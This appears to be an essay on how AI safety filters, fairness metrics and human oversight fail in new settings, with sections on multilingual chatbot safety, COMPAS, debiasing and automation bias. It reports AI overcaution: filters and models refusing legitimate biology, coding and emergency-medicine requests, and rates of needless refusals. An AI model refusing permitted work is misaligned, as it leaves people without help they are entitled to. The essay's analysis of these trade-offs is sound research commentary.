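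The gap in chatbot safety between English and African languages depends heavily on the model. Azime and colleagues had another AI model rate the safety of each chatbot's responses from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 98.8 in English and 96.7 in the African languages. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, fell from 87.5 to 68.5, and the older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 76.0 to 32.2. Many of the weaker models' failures were garbled or irrelevant replies. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance" and warn that it can make a model look safer than it is. If safety is measured by counting harmful answers, a chatbot that can't write a coherent sentence in Wolof can score well even though it gives few useful answers.

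AI judges are also less accurate in some languages than in others. The judge that Vij and colleagues used disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones, most often because it accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. Azime and colleagues used a newer judge and checked a sample by hand, but small differences between the scores they report still don't mean much.

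Vij and colleagues, who relied on the human ratings, found smaller gaps. In their tests of two older open-weight models, an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Every language stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. Mandarin and Japanese also lagged a little, even though both have plenty of training text. English was not always the safest language, as the two models did 8 and 14 points worse on privacy in English than in their best other language.

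Dialect can matter as much as language. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports that SpanEmo, a model that detects emotions in text, wrongly detected an emotion in 25% of texts with few features of African American English and in 60% of texts with many. The best models in the study wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in that dialect, and wrongly detected joy less often. A company that used detected anger as a sign of abuse would bring this error into its moderation, although the models studied are not themselves safety filters.

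Developers publish better figures than these. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 in seven languages and found that 94.67% of its answers to harmful requests were harmless, while it refused none of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The 94.67% figure combines all seven languages, so the model could be weaker in one of them. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, mentions only minimal differences between the same seven languages. But all seven are major written languages, and English is the only one included in *AfriGuard*.

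### Where the threshold is set

A filter can also fail in a new setting even when its error rates stay the same. Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A company installs it on a forum with many trolls, where 10% of messages are harmful, and on a hospital's message line for patients, where 0.5% are. Each service receives 20,000 messages.

| | Forum | Hospital line |
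|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 2,000 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 18,000 | 19,900 |
| Harmful messages flagged | 1,900 | 95 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 900 | 995 |
| Share of flags that are right | 68% | 9% |

The forum and the hospital line differ only in their base rate, *p*, the share of messages that are harmful. The share of flags that are right is 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)), which falls towards zero as harmful messages become rarer. To match the forum's 68%, the filter on the hospital line would have to wrongly flag only about 0.2% of harmless messages, instead of 5%, while still catching 95% of the harmful ones. Raising the threshold would reduce the false flags, but it would also let more harmful messages through.

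Ordinary testing can easily miss this problem. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a standard way to set a threshold. The researchers took 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts and chose the threshold that maximized the sum of the share of harmful texts caught and the share of harmless texts let through. On an evenly split test set like that, 95% of this filter's flags would be right. The rule doesn't account for the base rate, so it would give the same threshold for the forum and the hospital.

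Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what happens after a message is flagged. The filter may well be worth having if a nurse reads all 1,090 flagged messages and finds the 95 patients in danger. If the system blocks the messages instead, 995 patients who were not in danger get no answer.

When Anthropic put biology filters on Claude Fable 5, it openly accepted that they would flag many harmless requests and frustrate legitimate biologists, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Blocked requests go to a less capable model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early finding that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to that model. This figure averages over all users, most of whom presumably never ask about biology, so it offers little reassurance to someone who works in a lab.

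Refusal training has no single threshold, but changing a model's instructions can have much the same effect as moving one. When Anthropic added the standing instructions it uses in its consumer app, Fable 5.1's rate of harmless answers to harmful requests rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, and its rate of needless refusals rose from zero to 0.34%. If we treat every harmless answer as a refusal and apply those rates to the hospital line, the chatbot would refuse about 100 harmful messages and 68 harmless ones, so about 60% of its refusals would be right, which is far better than 9%. The improvement comes almost entirely from needless refusals being so rare, and they might not be as rare in Hausa or among toxicologists.

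A new use can also make the purpose of a request unclear. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes a prompt from someone preparing safety training for cleaning staff, who asked when a mixture of two common products becomes dangerous. Opus 4.6 and its predecessor both declined to give the figures but said never to mix the products. Another prompt asked which groups would suffer worst from exposure to a nerve agent. The older model treated this as a question about emergency medicine and answered, while the newer one treated it as possible planning for an attack and refused. Anthropic notes that the information is standard in emergency training. Neither model could check who was asking, and a hospital and the operator of a public website could reasonably want different answers.

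### An emergency text service in 55 languages

A city in Ohio offers a service that translates text messages to the emergency number 911 and advertises it as working in 55 languages. This translator fails in ways similar to a filter. Sara Court, a linguist, and Lara Downing, a social worker, visited the call centre in September 2025 with two colleagues who speak Arabic and Nepali. They describe the visit in *LLMs in the Real World*.

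Both colleagues had trouble using the service in their own languages, Arabic and Nepali, even though both would count as supported. The only Arabic it supported was Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, which people rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers come from a Bhutanese community that texts almost entirely in Latin letters. The Nepali speaker wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard.

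The service also makes errors hard to notice. The dispatcher sees the original message and the translation but usually can't read the original. The person texting doesn't see the translation, and nobody tells them a machine is involved. The software company had given the centre no evaluation data, and too few people had used the service for a statistical test. Small samples are a general problem in local testing, because errors often matter most in the rarest uses.

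*LLMs in the Real World* recommends keeping qualified human interpreters on standby for the most heavily used languages and letting people switch from the machine to a human at any point. Professional interpreters should also continually review real messages, with help from community groups who know how people write. Staff need a plan for the errors they expect, and users need a simple way to report harm. These measures cost money, but the city already pays interpreters for voice calls, and they handled about 4,000 of the 670,000 calls in 2024. The fair comparison for the machine translator is therefore with those interpreters, although press coverage tends to compare such tools with no language help at all.

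The evidence comes from one call centre and two testers and includes no error rates, so we can't use it to estimate how often the service fails. But it does expose a weakness in *AfriGuard*, where native speakers checked the translated prompts for accuracy and naturalness. A model could do well on those prompts and still fail on what people type when they are frightened and in a hurry.

### How far wider data and local testing help

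Developers can reply that they can fix all of these problems by training on more languages and dialects, testing with local people, and letting each customer adjust the policy. The evidence for the first of these fixes is fairly strong.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that safety training in many languages sharply reduced failure rates, often to zero, including in languages deliberately left out of the training. This counts against a pessimistic reading of the portability trap, in which every new language needs its own safety project. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* reports that training can also help with dialects. A model trained on text that included African American English did better on that dialect without making many new errors on other text.

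Azime and colleagues also trained models on their own data. This raised one small chatbot's average score for telling harmful from harmless prompts in African languages from 75.5 to 86.8. A filter with only 270 million parameters performed about as well as some filters 30 times its size. But the results were uneven. The same training raised another chatbot's score on English prompts from 41.8 to 82.0 but made it worse at naming the kind of harm. The small filter still did better in English than in the African languages. GPT-5.6 Luna, which nearly closed the gap in safety, still wrote much better in English, scoring 99.0 for language quality against 86.2.

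Local testing finds errors that nobody at headquarters would think to look for, such as the expired copyright. Vij and colleagues conclude that developers should adapt test prompts to each culture because literal translation isn't enough. When English and non-English ratings of the same prompt differed, over 80% of the mismatches arose because the model had given a different answer, rather than because the institutes' annotators had judged the same answer differently.

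The effect of Anthropic's standing instructions shows that adjustable policies are easy to provide. But an adjustment usually reduces one kind of error by increasing another. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refuses more legitimate ones. Better training can reduce both kinds of error at once. When training can't reduce them further, someone still has to decide how many needless refusals to accept to prevent one harmful answer, and a hospital and its customers may disagree about that number.

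### When people disagree about what counts as harm

Everyone would agree that a garbled reply in Wolof and a translator that can't read Nepali as Nepalis write it are failures, and more data can fix both. Someone who knows Canadian law can fix the copyright problem without any data. Some of the gaps that Saakyan and colleagues measured are of a different kind.

One comment in the data asked how many more decades it would take the Roman Catholic Church to wise up. Among raters from countries high on self-expression, all five from traditional countries found it harmful, but none of the eight from secular countries did. Another comment wished Uganda well in fighting "violent homosexuality". Eleven of the 15 raters from secular, self-expressive countries found it harmful, compared with one of five from secular countries where survival values are stronger. More raters would measure these splits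 more precisely, but a developer would still have to decide which label to use.

Saakyan and colleagues count an item as missed harm if a filter passes it and even one group considers it unsafe. This rule is defensible for a company that fears overlooking people, but it lets any group that objects decide for everyone, and a filter that followed it would remove both comments. Majority voting would let the largest group decide. Researchers often don't say whose judgement should count. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers on making language models behave in socially desirable ways. Its annotators most often labelled a paper's aim "underspecified", and in many papers it was unclear which population was meant. If a team doesn't specify whose judgement counts, its labellers' opinions decide by default.

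If each country had its own filter, the comment about the church could stay up in one country and come down in another, and each filter's decisions would match the judgments of most local raters. But the comment about Uganda would stay up wherever few people object to it, and those may be the places where gay people have the most reason to fear it.

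## Why a single formula for fairness cannot settle what is fair

More raters could not settle whether the comment about the Catholic Church was harmful. Researchers can write fairness as an equation and check whether a system satisfies it, which can make fairness look easier to settle than harm. But *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) mentions more than 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, and some of the most popular ones conflict.

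### The dispute over COMPAS

The conflict became famous because of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to help decide whom to hold in jail before trial. In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how ProPublica's reporters compared two years of the county's scores with later criminal records.

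The reporters counted defendants as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, and they treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. By these measures, the tool wrongly predicted that 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend would do so, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it wrongly predicted that 48% of white defendants would not, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

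Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that this was the wrong test. It argued that a score is fair if it means the same risk for everyone who receives it. On ProPublica's own figures, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants who scored 5 or more reoffended. Chouldechova (2017) checked the county's data in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* and found that COMPAS roughly passed the company's test.

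Northpointe and ProPublica both calculated correctly, but they measured different things. Northpointe looked at people with a given score and checked how many went on to reoffend. This matches the position of a judge, who knows the score but not the future. ProPublica grouped people by whether they had reoffended and checked what scores they had received, which is closer to the position of someone who was jailed but would not have reoffended.

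Both sides also relied on earlier choices about what to count, such as using arrests to measure crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people in the data may have reoffended without being caught. If police catch one group more often than another, every measure in the dispute could mislead. The cut-off score was also a choice. Critics thought 5 was too low, but when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, the gap between the groups' false alarms grew.

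A data error can distort one fairness measure more than another. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica built its two-year dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorts the figures Northpointe cared about but barely affects those in ProPublica's complaint.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two tests are connected by a short identity. It uses four quantities, each measured within one group:

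- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high risk who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the score flags anyway.

The identity is:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

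It follows from counting. In a group of *N* people, *Np* reoffend, and the score correctly flags *Np*(1 − FNR) of them. A fraction PPV of all flags are correct and the remaining 1 − PPV are wrong, so multiplying the number of correct flags by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

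Suppose 50% of people reoffend in one group of 3,000 and 20% in another group of the same size. Suppose also that in both groups, 60% of the people the score flags reoffend, and the score misses 30% of reoffenders.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 1,500 | 600 |
| People who do not | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 1,050 | 420 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 700 | 280 |
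| Share of flags that are right (PPV) | 60% | 60% |
| Share of reoffenders missed (FNR) | 30% | 30% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged (FPR) | 47% | 12% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, yet a person in Group A who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged. This can happen without anyone being prejudiced. The content filter on the hospital line had the reverse problem. Its error rates matched those on the forum, so the share of its flags that were correct had to be lower.

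A designer can equalise the false positive rates, but only by giving up something else. Lowering Group A's rate to 12% while keeping 60% of flags right would mean missing 82.5% of the group's reoffenders. On the COMPAS data, Chouldechova estimates that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white rate in this way would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. The designer could instead let the share of correct flags differ between groups. If a score missed 30% of reoffenders and wrongly flagged 30% of everyone else in both groups, 70% of its flags would be right in Group A and 37% in Group B. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same flag differently depending on the defendant's group.

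The identity also shows roughly how much of the COMPAS gap came from base rates. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. By itself, that difference would make the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one. The actual ratio was 1.9, mostly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones. Some gap was therefore unavoidable if a flag had to indicate the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups, but it did not have to be that large.

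### What the theorem leaves open

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores that express probabilities. They considered three fairness conditions. Among people who receive a 30% risk score, about 30% of each group should reoffend. The average score of those who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of those who do not. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or both groups reoffend at the same rate.

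They also proved that a score can come very close to meeting all three only in cases close to one of those exceptions. How much this matters in practice depends on how large a gap people will tolerate. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites a study of 18 real datasets that allowed small disparities and found many models that were approximately fair on several measures at once. Chouldechova likewise found that letting the meaning of a COMPAS flag differ slightly between the races allowed a wide range of error rates. But disparities are harder to shrink when the base rates are 50% and 20%. Even if flags were right 70% of the time in Group A and only 50% in Group B, the false positive rates would still be 30% and 17.5%.

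There are reasons to prefer one measure of fairness over another, although people sometimes take the theorem to mean that any choice is as good as another, and Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation. One reason is how a high score affects the people who receive it. Suppose it adds six months to a sentence. Chouldechova shows that, among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in punishment between the groups is the extra sentence multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, that comes to about 1.3 months more for Black defendants. Anyone who thinks punishing people who would not reoffend is the worst mistake a court can make has a good reason to care more about that gap than about whether a score of 7 indicates the same risk in every group.

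The conflict would remain if judges decided without software, although their errors would be harder to tabulate. The identity holds for any method of sorting people into two categories, including a judge's instinct, and Kleinberg and colleagues state that their result also covers human decision-makers.

### Green's charge of ethical solutionism

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green thinks that researchers who argue over these measures mostly overlook the social conditions behind much of the harm of discrimination. In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), he accuses the technology world of "ethical solutionism", which means offering ethics principles and practices as the solution to problems that technology has failed to solve or has made worse. His main example is algorithmic fairness, which responds to discrimination with narrow mathematical definitions. This criticism goes further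 than the formalism trap, since a definition could capture fairness quite well and still distract people from the social conditions.

Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) supports the charge with a thought experiment about a perfect risk score, which would make no mistakes and so would meet both ProPublica's and Northpointe's fairness criteria. In the example above, it would flag half of Group A and a fifth of Group B. If courts jailed everyone it flagged, Group A would go to jail at two and a half times the rate of Group B. Green argues that Black Americans' higher measured risk is largely a product of past and present discrimination, so jailing them based on even a flawless score would punish them for having suffered it.

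This is a strong argument, and it doesn't depend on the impossibility theorem. Accuracy removes the conflict between the formulas but not the injustice that worries Green.

Green therefore wants reformers to change what happens before and after the decision. Governments can first reduce the difference in risk through education, welfare and housing, and by repealing laws that criminalised behaviour to subjugate minorities. They can also change the consequences of a high score, for example by having courts respond with social and material support instead of jail. Green reports that several American programmes of this kind have improved defendants' well-being and reduced reoffending. Several jurisdictions have also stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and observed no increase in reoffending.

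Which errors matter most depends on what a score is used for. If a high score brings help with housing or drug treatment, a false positive wastes money on someone who did not strictly need the help, and missing someone who did need it is the more serious mistake. On ProPublica's figures, white reoffenders would be missed most often, since 48% of them had low scores. The same tool with the same errors would then disadvantage white defendants instead. It is therefore hard to see how anyone could certify a score as fair without knowing how a court will use it.

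"Escaping" is a slightly generous description, though. Green concedes that satisfying every definition at once remains strictly impossible in an unequal society, but argues that the conflict matters less when less depends on the decision. If a support programme has 200 places and 500 people who could use one, someone still has to rank them. The reforms that would bring base rates together could also take decades, and judges have to decide cases in the meantime. Green still considers formal methods appropriate where the disparities do not reflect a social hierarchy and the decision does not make one worse.

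### What formal measures are good for

In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) accept much of this criticism. They "emphatically reject" the idea that technology can solve injustice by itself, but argue that formal mathematical work can support broader reform. Two of them, Kleinberg and Raghavan, helped to prove the impossibility theorem.

One use of fairness metrics is diagnosis. ProPublica's complaint would have been an anecdote without false positive rates. Abebe and colleagues mention Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that commercial facial analysis systems performed significantly worse on women and people with darker skin. Their measurements helped bring about technical improvements, which Microsoft and IBM reported, and a political debate about whether police should have the technology at all. Further research and advocacy led some governments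 to restrict or ban facial recognition.

Writing a formula can also expose a disagreement that vague language had hidden. Suppose a government wants to use subsidies to protect households from a sudden loss of income. It could try to minimise the number of households that fall into serious difficulty, or to protect the household in most danger. Abebe and colleagues report that these goals can rank households in exactly the opposite order, even though they sound like the same policy. Similarly, the legal concern is that a defendant will flee or hurt someone, but some pretrial tools count any missed court date, including one that a bus ticket would have prevented. Anyone who reads the tool's specification can object to that, but a judge's private idea of "risk" is harder to challenge.

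Mathematics can also show that a promise cannot be kept. The impossibility theorem, for example, shows that no vendor can sell a court a score that is fair in every sense, however much the score is improved. This complicates the charge of ethical solutionism, because people working on fairness formulas produced some of the best evidence against a universal one.

The benefits of fairness measures depend on how people use them. If an employer selects one protected group at less than 80% of the rate of another, American employment regulators treat the gap as strong evidence of discrimination. Abebe and colleagues describe how this rule of thumb became a goal in itself, and how some practitioners enforced it strictly while neglecting other kinds of discrimination. A formula also doesn't open a debate to people who can't understand it. Datta and colleagues cite research in which non-experts struggled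 to understand common fairness definitions and disagreed with some of them. People who better understood the definition based on equal selection rates tended to like it less.

Green's views are therefore closer to those of Abebe and colleagues than the phrase "ethical solutionism" suggests. Green also credits statistical analysis with exposing the effects of police stop-and-frisk searches. The two sides differ mainly over whether fairness research in practice draws attention to political questions or away from them, and neither has measured this.

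### Debiasing language models

The same conflict that arose over COMPAS arises when a language model makes predictions about people, because the identity applies to any yes-or-no prediction. Debiasing means altering a model or its outputs to reduce stereotypes or unequal treatment. For example, *Fairness Mediator* (2025) tested a debiasing method on a version of Llama 2 with a standard income dataset. It reports improvements of about 84% and 66% on two measures of fairness between groups, beating a rival method on both. But both measures compare error rates, as ProPublica did. If high incomes are more common in one group, an imperfect model with exactly equal error rates must give more reliable predictions for one group than for the other, so it would still be unfair by Northpointe's standard.

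Most of what language models write is not a prediction of this kind. No later outcome, such as an arrest, can show whether a story about a nurse was correct, so there is no base rate of correct answers and the theorem does not apply. Researchers do find conflicts in language models, but these are side effects of particular methods. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that reducing one bias can worsen other, untargeted biases. *Defenses at Odds* (2026) applied fairness, safety and privacy fixes one after another to models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The same safety training after the same fairness fix had opposite effects in different models. This weakens the case for a universal fix, but it also suggests that some of these conflicts are avoidable, unlike the one over COMPAS. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) warns that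 most evaluations are short-term and that biases that seem fixed may return as developers update a model or as people use it.

The choice of measure is contested even without a theorem. *Defenses at Odds* measures fairness with StereoSet, which tests whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences to alternatives. A model gets the best possible score if it prefers the stereotype exactly half the time, and a preference for the opposite counts against it just as much. In *Equity Bias*, Lockwood (2026) objects to neutrality as a goal because any system reflects somebody's knowledge and values, and points out that nobody wants a model to be neutral about human trafficking. Lockwood argues that debiasing often hides the dominant group's assumptions, and that developers should make a system's biases visible so that people can challenge them.

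Almost everyone agrees about trafficking, but there is less agreement about how a model should portray nurses. It could make half of its fictional nurses men, or it could match the share of men in the profession. A children's publisher might want the first and a labour economist the second, and a StereoSet score would not show that either was wrong.

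## How people adapt to safety features: human review and age checks

Even when people agree on what a feature should achieve, they may change their behaviour once it is in place. Selbst and colleagues call the failure to foresee this the "ripple effect trap". A feature can therefore do well in a test but have little effect in use, or an unwanted one.

In 2018 a team that included Kleinberg simulated what would happen if courts used an algorithm's predictions to decide which defendants to release on bail. Crime, which the team measured mainly by missed court dates, could fall by up to 24.7%, or the jailing rate by up to 41.9%. *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review of research on AI in the courts, also describes the first randomised field trial of a risk score. In that trial judges saw the score but still made the decision, and they made about as many mistakes with it as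 without it.

The trial used a different, simpler score, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But the simulation left out the judges, who can ignore a good recommendation or follow a bad one.

Policymakers often recommend human review of AI systems' decisions and age checks for users. Both safeguards depend heavily on how people respond to them.

### What the EU expects of human reviewers

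The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, border control and other settings where mistakes can seriously harm people. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the law as amended to July 2026, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. Developers must enable the people assigned to oversight to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

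The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But this requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, though a false match in those settings can do a great deal of harm.

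According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, these requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. For now, the evidence on whether people can provide this oversight comes from older policies and from experiments.

### Green's case against relying on review

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight such policies require. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Others let a machine advise as long as a person has discretion over the final decision. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight by people who can override the algorithm, understand how it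 works and weigh other information against it.

Green finds a weakness in each. An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each one without really considering it. People with discretion often use it badly, because they struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. For example, police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. As for meaningful oversight, explanations of an algorithm's output have led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias has persisted even after training and instructions to check the system. If Green is right, making reviewers aware of automation bias, as the AI Act requires, may do little to reduce it.

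Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence of a defendant, Loomis, because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that can only support decisions judges would have made anyway. The rule also shifts the blame for mistakes from the officials who chose the algorithm to the employee who failed to override it.

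This complaint is more convincing against the Wisconsin ruling than against the AI Act, which has other requirements for high-risk systems and relies on oversight particularly for the risks that remain after developers meet them. But Green's dilemma about overrides applies to both. An agency whose staff often have to correct an unreliable algorithm should improve it or stop using it, and letting staff correct an algorithm does little good if they can't tell when it is wrong.

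### How judges respond to risk scores

Kentucky made pretrial risk assessments mandatory in 2011, and the law professor Megan Stevenson later studied the effects. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, and by more among those the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared, which a six-month evaluation would have missed. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said.

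Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found a similar decline in Virginia, where judges received risk scores at sentencing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the recommendations there lost influence over time. Judges tended to give Black defendants longer sentences when they departed from the recommendations.

The randomised trial covered 1,891 cases. Judges followed the score's recommendation about 70% of the time, but seeing the score made no significant difference to how often they were too harsh or too lenient. Ben-Michael and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), also used the trial's data to estimate that decisions on cash bail would have been worse if the score had replaced the judge. This result counts against removing the human as a solution to poor human review.

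Observational studies are slightly more favourable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies that found small reductions in both jailing and reoffending where courts had adopted risk tools. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the field trial deserves more weight, although it tested only one tool.

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, some of whom cited risk scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. This helped them cope with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. A score that a court buys to make decisions more consistent can therefore become a convenient justification for strict ones. Interviews can't show how often this happens, but they help explain how courts can use a tool daily without making more accurate decisions.

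Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too much on scores. This only partly contradicts Green, who also says that judges often override algorithms, usually for the worse. It suggests that warning judges about automation bias would be the wrong remedy, because they more often disregard the score for poor reasons.

### When reviewers defer to the machine

Over-reliance is easier to find in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

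| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column matters most for a safeguard, because the reviewer is there to catch the machine's mistakes. The radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the advice was good, but even the most experienced caught fewer than half of the errors. However, the system was fake and made far more mistakes than a hospital would probably tolerate, so the figures don't carry over directly to practice.

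The result also bears on the EU's two-person rule, because separate verification helps only to the extent that the two reviewers err for different reasons. Suppose a facial recognition system produces 100 false matches and each reviewer wrongly accepts half of them. If the reviewers make their mistakes independently, about 25 false matches get past both. But if both accept the same 50 because they trust the system, the second reviewer catches none of the first reviewer's mistakes.

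More recent experiments suggest that effort is part of the explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they already had a favourable view of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulation in which 223 health professionals diagnosed much more accurately with correct AI advice but did worse than their own baseline with incorrect advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* also cites a randomised trial in which doctors using a state-of-the-art language model showed significant automation bias when the model was wrong.

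Doctors don't always defer to AI, though. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients in which researchers did little better than chance at telling the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, but the result would have been the same if they had ignored it completely. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions an earlier experiment in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well on its own. Those doctors may have discounted good advice, as some judges do.

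### Conditions in which review helps

Human review works better when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how AI systems treat the output of other software, also summarises the research on people. Explanations can increase over-reliance, as Green says, but they reduce it when they make the machine's output easy to verify. Having people decide for themselves before they see the recommendation also helps.

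These findings explain why keeping a human in charge can work much better in one arrangement than in another. A nurse can easily judge a flagged message on the hospital line, but the 911 dispatcher in Ohio can't check a translation from Arabic. Even the nurse can correct only false alarms, because a nurse who reads only flagged messages never sees the harmful ones that the filter missed.

Reviewers can also help when they have relevant information that the algorithm lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. These judges seemed to make good use of details outside its data, and were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Less successful judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial.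 Both groups were equally free to disagree with the algorithm. Green acknowledges an evaluation of a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

Green would instead move oversight from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and provide evidence that staff can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. The public would then have to review and approve the proposal. The field trial of risk scores is the kind of evidence Green has in mind, and a court that relied on it would have trouble showing that the score improved anything. Agencies required to run such trials first would presumably adopt fewer tools, including some good ones. Green would accept losing some good tools when the decision is as serious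 as jailing someone, and the record in the courts so far suggests that the loss would be small.

### Techno-legal solutionism

Laws that protect children online produce more complicated reactions, because companies, parents and children all respond to them. In *Techno-legal Solutionism*, a paper on American proposals, Angel and boyd (2024) use the title phrase for laws that require companies to fix social problems through design. Their main target is the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill first introduced in the US Senate in 2022. The version they analyse would impose a duty of care on platforms, requiring them to take "reasonable measures" in their design to prevent and mitigate harms to minors, including anxiety, depression, eating disorders and bullying.

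Angel and boyd contrast the duty of care with rules about particular features, such as limits on video autoplay. They compare the duty of care to making carmakers responsible for preventing every accident, and feature rules to making them fit seatbelts. A company can switch off autoplay, but it can't ensure that a teenager's classmates include her or that news of a natural disaster doesn't frighten her. Research on whether social media causes poor mental health is mixed. A panel of the US National Academies found both good and bad outcomes associated with it and rejected the strong causal claims common in public debate.

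They expect companies that cannot meet the law's demands to make a show of safety instead. Platforms might also remove material about gender or sexuality in case a hostile state attorney general calls it harmful, which would hurt some of the young people the law is supposed to protect. They also share Morozov's worry that quick fixes draw support away from other reforms, such as mental health care and school programmes that teach social and emotional skills, which have better evidence.

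The comparison with preventing every accident is a little unfair, since the bill requires reasonable measures, not perfect results, and doesn't require platforms to stop minors from deliberately searching for content. But Angel and boyd are right that nobody knows what a reasonable measure against anxiety would be, and a company that doesn't know what the law requires has a reason to remove too much.

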